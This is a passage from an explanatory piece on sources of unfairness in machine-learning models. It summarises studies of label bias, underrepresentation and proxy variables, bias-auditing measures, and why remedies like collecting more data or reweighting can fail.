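Relabelling at random is unrealistic because real mistakes tend to affect doubtful cases. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, altered only borderline cases. Their models classified breast X-rays as dense or not dense, and the groups were images from three makes of scanner, which a model could tell apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They also tried this on a random third of the images, which no model could distinguish from the rest.

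The table shows what share of the affected group's dense-tissue images the model correctly identified. The researchers used either correct or altered records to set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag 10 per cent of images without dense tissue.

| Group with altered records | Before the alteration | Threshold set on correct records | Threshold set on altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
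| Smallest group (3% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Largest group (89% of images) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third of images | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

The altered records made correctly flagged images look like false positives, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10 per cent. In the last row, the model's performance fell just as much on the other two-thirds of the images. A comparison between groups would therefore have found no difference, although the model was missing about twice as many dense images as before.

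### Adding one bias at a time

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* makes the broadest comparison of the sources, using five datasets of ordinary records and two of medical images. The researchers removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They left the test data untouched and repeated each experiment ten times.

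The main measure was the gap in *true positive rates*, the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model correctly identifies. For the income data, this is the share of high earners whom the model identifies as high earners. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for logistic regression on ordinary records and neural networks on images. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last column shows how well the inputs reveal the group.

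| Prediction and groups | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of outcomes flipped | All outcomes flipped | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), men and women | 8 | 9 | 21* | 21* | 55* | 0.93 |
| Income (Adult), married and unmarried | 36 | 37 | 29* | 43* | 63* | 0.99 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), white and Black | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime in an area, white and other | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67* | 0.98 |
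| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Credit, over 25 and younger | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6* | 9* | 48* | Over 0.99 |
| Skin conditions, lighter and very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16* | 28* | 0.89 |

Removing four-fifths of the disadvantaged group made no significant difference to any of these gaps. Removing the whole group significantly widened only the gap between men and women, in both the income data and the chest X-rays. Women made up nearly half of the X-ray patients, so removing them also nearly halved the training data. The gap between married and unmarried people shrank. Only 7 per cent of unmarried people in the data had high incomes, compared with 45 per cent of married people, and a model trained without unmarried people probably couldn't learn to predict lower incomes for them.

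Flipping a fifth of the favourable outcomes widened four of the eight gaps significantly. After all of them were flipped, the gaps were largest in the four comparisons where group membership was easiest to predict from the inputs. When the researchers removed the inputs most closely related to sex from the income data, one at a time, flipping outcomes widened the gap less and less, as the formula predicts.

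The COMPAS results show why a gap alone can mislead. Flipping every favourable outcome for Black defendants barely changed the gap, which went from 17 points to 15. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model correctly identified fell from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants and from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants. A support vector classifier, another type of model, closed the gap completely by predicting that everyone would reoffend.

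The study is good evidence that target bias can do great damage and that a group's scarcity often does little. It is weaker evidence for a general ranking of the sources, because flipping a fifth of a group's outcomes and removing four-fifths of its members can't be compared on a common scale. The gaps in the crime and credit data also varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 13 points, that the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

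The flips were also random, whereas real target bias may depend on the inputs. If the lender's staff misrecorded outcomes only for seasonal workers, the model could learn to penalize seasonal work, even if the inputs as a whole revealed little about group membership. The AUC for predicting group membership would then understate the risk.

### Dividing the blame

The share of a gap that an auditor attributes to each source can depend on the order of the repairs. In the credit card example, correcting the outcomes cut the model's gap by 5 points, and then correcting the incomes cut it by another 5. Those 10 points represent 200 applicants in group B. Suppose 100 of them needed only correct outcomes to be approved, 40 needed only correct incomes, and 60 needed both. Correcting the incomes first would then have cut the gap by 2 points, and correcting the outcomes second would have cut it by 8.

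| Order of repairs | Credited to correct outcomes | Credited to correct incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes first | 100 people (5 points) | 100 people (5 points) |
| Incomes first | 160 people (8 points) | 40 people (2 points) |

The 60 people who needed both repairs count towards whichever repair was made second. If either repair alone had been enough for them, they would have counted towards the first. An auditor can average the two orders, which gives 6.5 points for outcomes and 3.5 for incomes, but the average is only an accounting convention. Reporting both orders is more honest, and the lender needs both repairs anyway.

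The comparison of men's and women's incomes is a starker example. The gap was 8 points with unaltered data, 21 when a fifth of women's favourable outcomes were flipped, 21 when the training data contained no women, and about 20 with both problems. An auditor who faced both and corrected the outcomes first would see no improvement, because the data would contain no women's outcomes to correct. Adding women with correct outcomes would then cut the gap to 8 points, so their absence would seem to be the whole cause. If the auditor first added women with flipped outcomes, the gap would stay about the same until the auditor corrected those outcomes, and target bias would seem to be the whole cause.

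### Measures calculated from the data alone

Few auditors have untouched test data, so the same researchers proposed three measures that don't need them and combined them into a *Data Bias Profile*:

- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. For the invented lender's applicants it is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.
- *Separation difference* is meant to detect target bias. It averages two differences in how well a model ranks people. Suppose the lender's model ranks repayers in A above defaulters in B 90 per cent of the time, but repayers in B above defaulters in A only 70 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.20. Within the groups, its AUC is 0.82 for A and 0.76 for B, a difference of 0.06. The average is 0.13.
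- *Proxy strength* is the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other inputs.

The researchers tested the measures by removing people, flipping outcomes and adding an input related to group membership. Each measure rose with the bias it was designed to detect and stayed fairly stable under the other two, except that separation difference barely responded to flipped outcomes in the COMPAS data. The profile also offered some guidance on remedies. Removing the input most closely related to marital status greatly reduced the disparities in the income data, where proxies were strong, but a similar removal did almost nothing in the employment data, where they were weak.

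In these tests, the researchers knew what each measure had been before they altered the data. An auditor sees only the final value, and the profile has no cut-offs for deciding whether 0.13 is high. Separation difference can also be high without any target bias, for example because many minority applicants have thin credit files. A high value is a reason to re-examine a sample of outcomes.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a rival method, AEquity. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of people with the same outcome, and estimates from the learning curve how many examples each group requires. If the groups need very different numbers, the outcome may not mean the same thing for both, and the method recommends another target. It also makes an estimate for the groups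 combined. If combining them makes learning harder, it recommends collecting more data from the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, it recommends collecting balanced data.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the hospital data in which predicted costs had understated Black patients' needs. Using only 1,024 patients, they found that the required numbers for Black and white patients rated high-risk differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total cost, but didn't differ significantly when it was the number of chronic conditions. The comparison therefore identified the better target. But AEquity has no absolute scale either, and it can't identify why two groups differ.

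### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

Other research supports parts of the ranking. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), randomly removing members of a group had no effect on fairness measures except in extreme cases, where the results became too unstable to interpret. In the medical imaging experiments, too, target bias was most visible as a disparity when the inputs revealed the group.

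Gulamali and colleagues provide the main counter-evidence. Using their method to choose whose chest X-rays to collect narrowed the gap in AUC between Black and white patients by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis. More data from the right group can therefore help a lot. However, for consolidation, a lung condition, the gap narrowed by only 29 per cent and AUC fell by about 0.04 for both groups. With a larger model, the biggest gap, for collapsed lungs, shrank only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They could not check the X-rays for target bias because they had no better diagnoses to compare with the recorded ones.

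Face recognition may differ from tasks such as predicting income, where a model can apply much of what it learns from men to women. Face-recognition software has to learn which details distinguish one person from another, and these may vary between groups. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) found that fine and coarse patterns in an image mattered to different degrees for different ethnic groups. When they trained models on three of four ethnic groups, accuracy fell sharply for the group they had left out.

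Equal numbers of faces do not guarantee equal accuracy, though. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 mixes of African, Asian, Indian and white faces, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. A mix with 30 per cent African faces gave more even accuracy across the groups than a balanced mix, with the same average of about 75 per cent. The most even results came from a mix of 25 per cent African and 75 per cent Asian faces. A developer who aims only for evenness could end up with software that is equally inaccurate for every group.

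More recent evidence supports balancing the training data. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a balanced set of artificial faces. When a model was trained on it, the error rate for the worst-served racial group was, on average, 1.10 times the rate for the best-served group, compared with 1.53 times for Vec2Face, an earlier artificial dataset. But the new model was less accurate overall, and lower accuracy can shrink this ratio by itself, as a lower threshold did for the British police software.

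### Remedies that fail after a wrong diagnosis

Collecting more data can do harm if the new outcomes are as skewed as the old ones. The applicants in the earlier example all scored 0.22 because the lender's records overstated group B's default rate. If the lender mistook the problem for underrepresentation and collected six times as many files from group B, that group's share of the files on such applicants would rise from 20 to 60 per cent. Every applicant's score would rise to 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.26, and the lender would refuse them all.

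*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that, when outcomes are even slightly biased, leaving a group out of the training data may be better for its members. With a fifth of the favourable outcomes flipped, excluding the group gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for unmarried people, but excluding them also narrowed the gap when no outcomes were flipped. These results are a good reason to check outcomes for bias before adding data, but not a good reason to exclude a group.

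Giving a scarce group more weight has the same weakness as collecting more skewed files. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulated a lender in 16 scenarios that combined different degrees of prejudice and underrepresentation. In models trained once on all the data, automatic reweighting usually made approvals slightly fairer, but large gaps remained. Requiring equal error rates also helped little in most scenarios. This is unsurprising if the recorded approvals are prejudiced, because a model can reproduce them equally accurately for both groups. Requiring equal approval rates was the fairest option by the study's measures in all 16 scenarios. It does not depend on the recorded outcomes, but it would be the wrong remedy if the groups really differed in risk, unless the lender had decided on moral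 grounds to accept the cost.

Removing information about group membership can also fail. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) proves that when the people a model will assess resemble those in its training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise use always discards something useful. Removal can improve predictions only if the link between group and outcome is a fault in the training data that will be absent when the model is used.

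The data alone can't show which sources of unfairness are present, because the same records always fit several causal explanations. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives three reasons a model might use a patient's sex to diagnose disease from chest X-rays. More men than women may have the disease, doctors may diagnose one sex later, when the disease looks more severe, or they may apply different standards when they record a diagnosis. Only the last is target bias. If the disease looks different in each sex, it may also be harder to detect in one of them, so *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns against treating an accuracy gap by itself as proof of bias. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to judge which explanation is right.

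A lender can limit the cost of a wrong diagnosis by trying a remedy on a small scale first. Before it buys thousands of new files on group B, it could buy 200 and have reviewers check the outcomes against payment histories. If a quarter of the recorded defaults turn out to be late payments, the lender would do better to spend the money correcting the files it already has.
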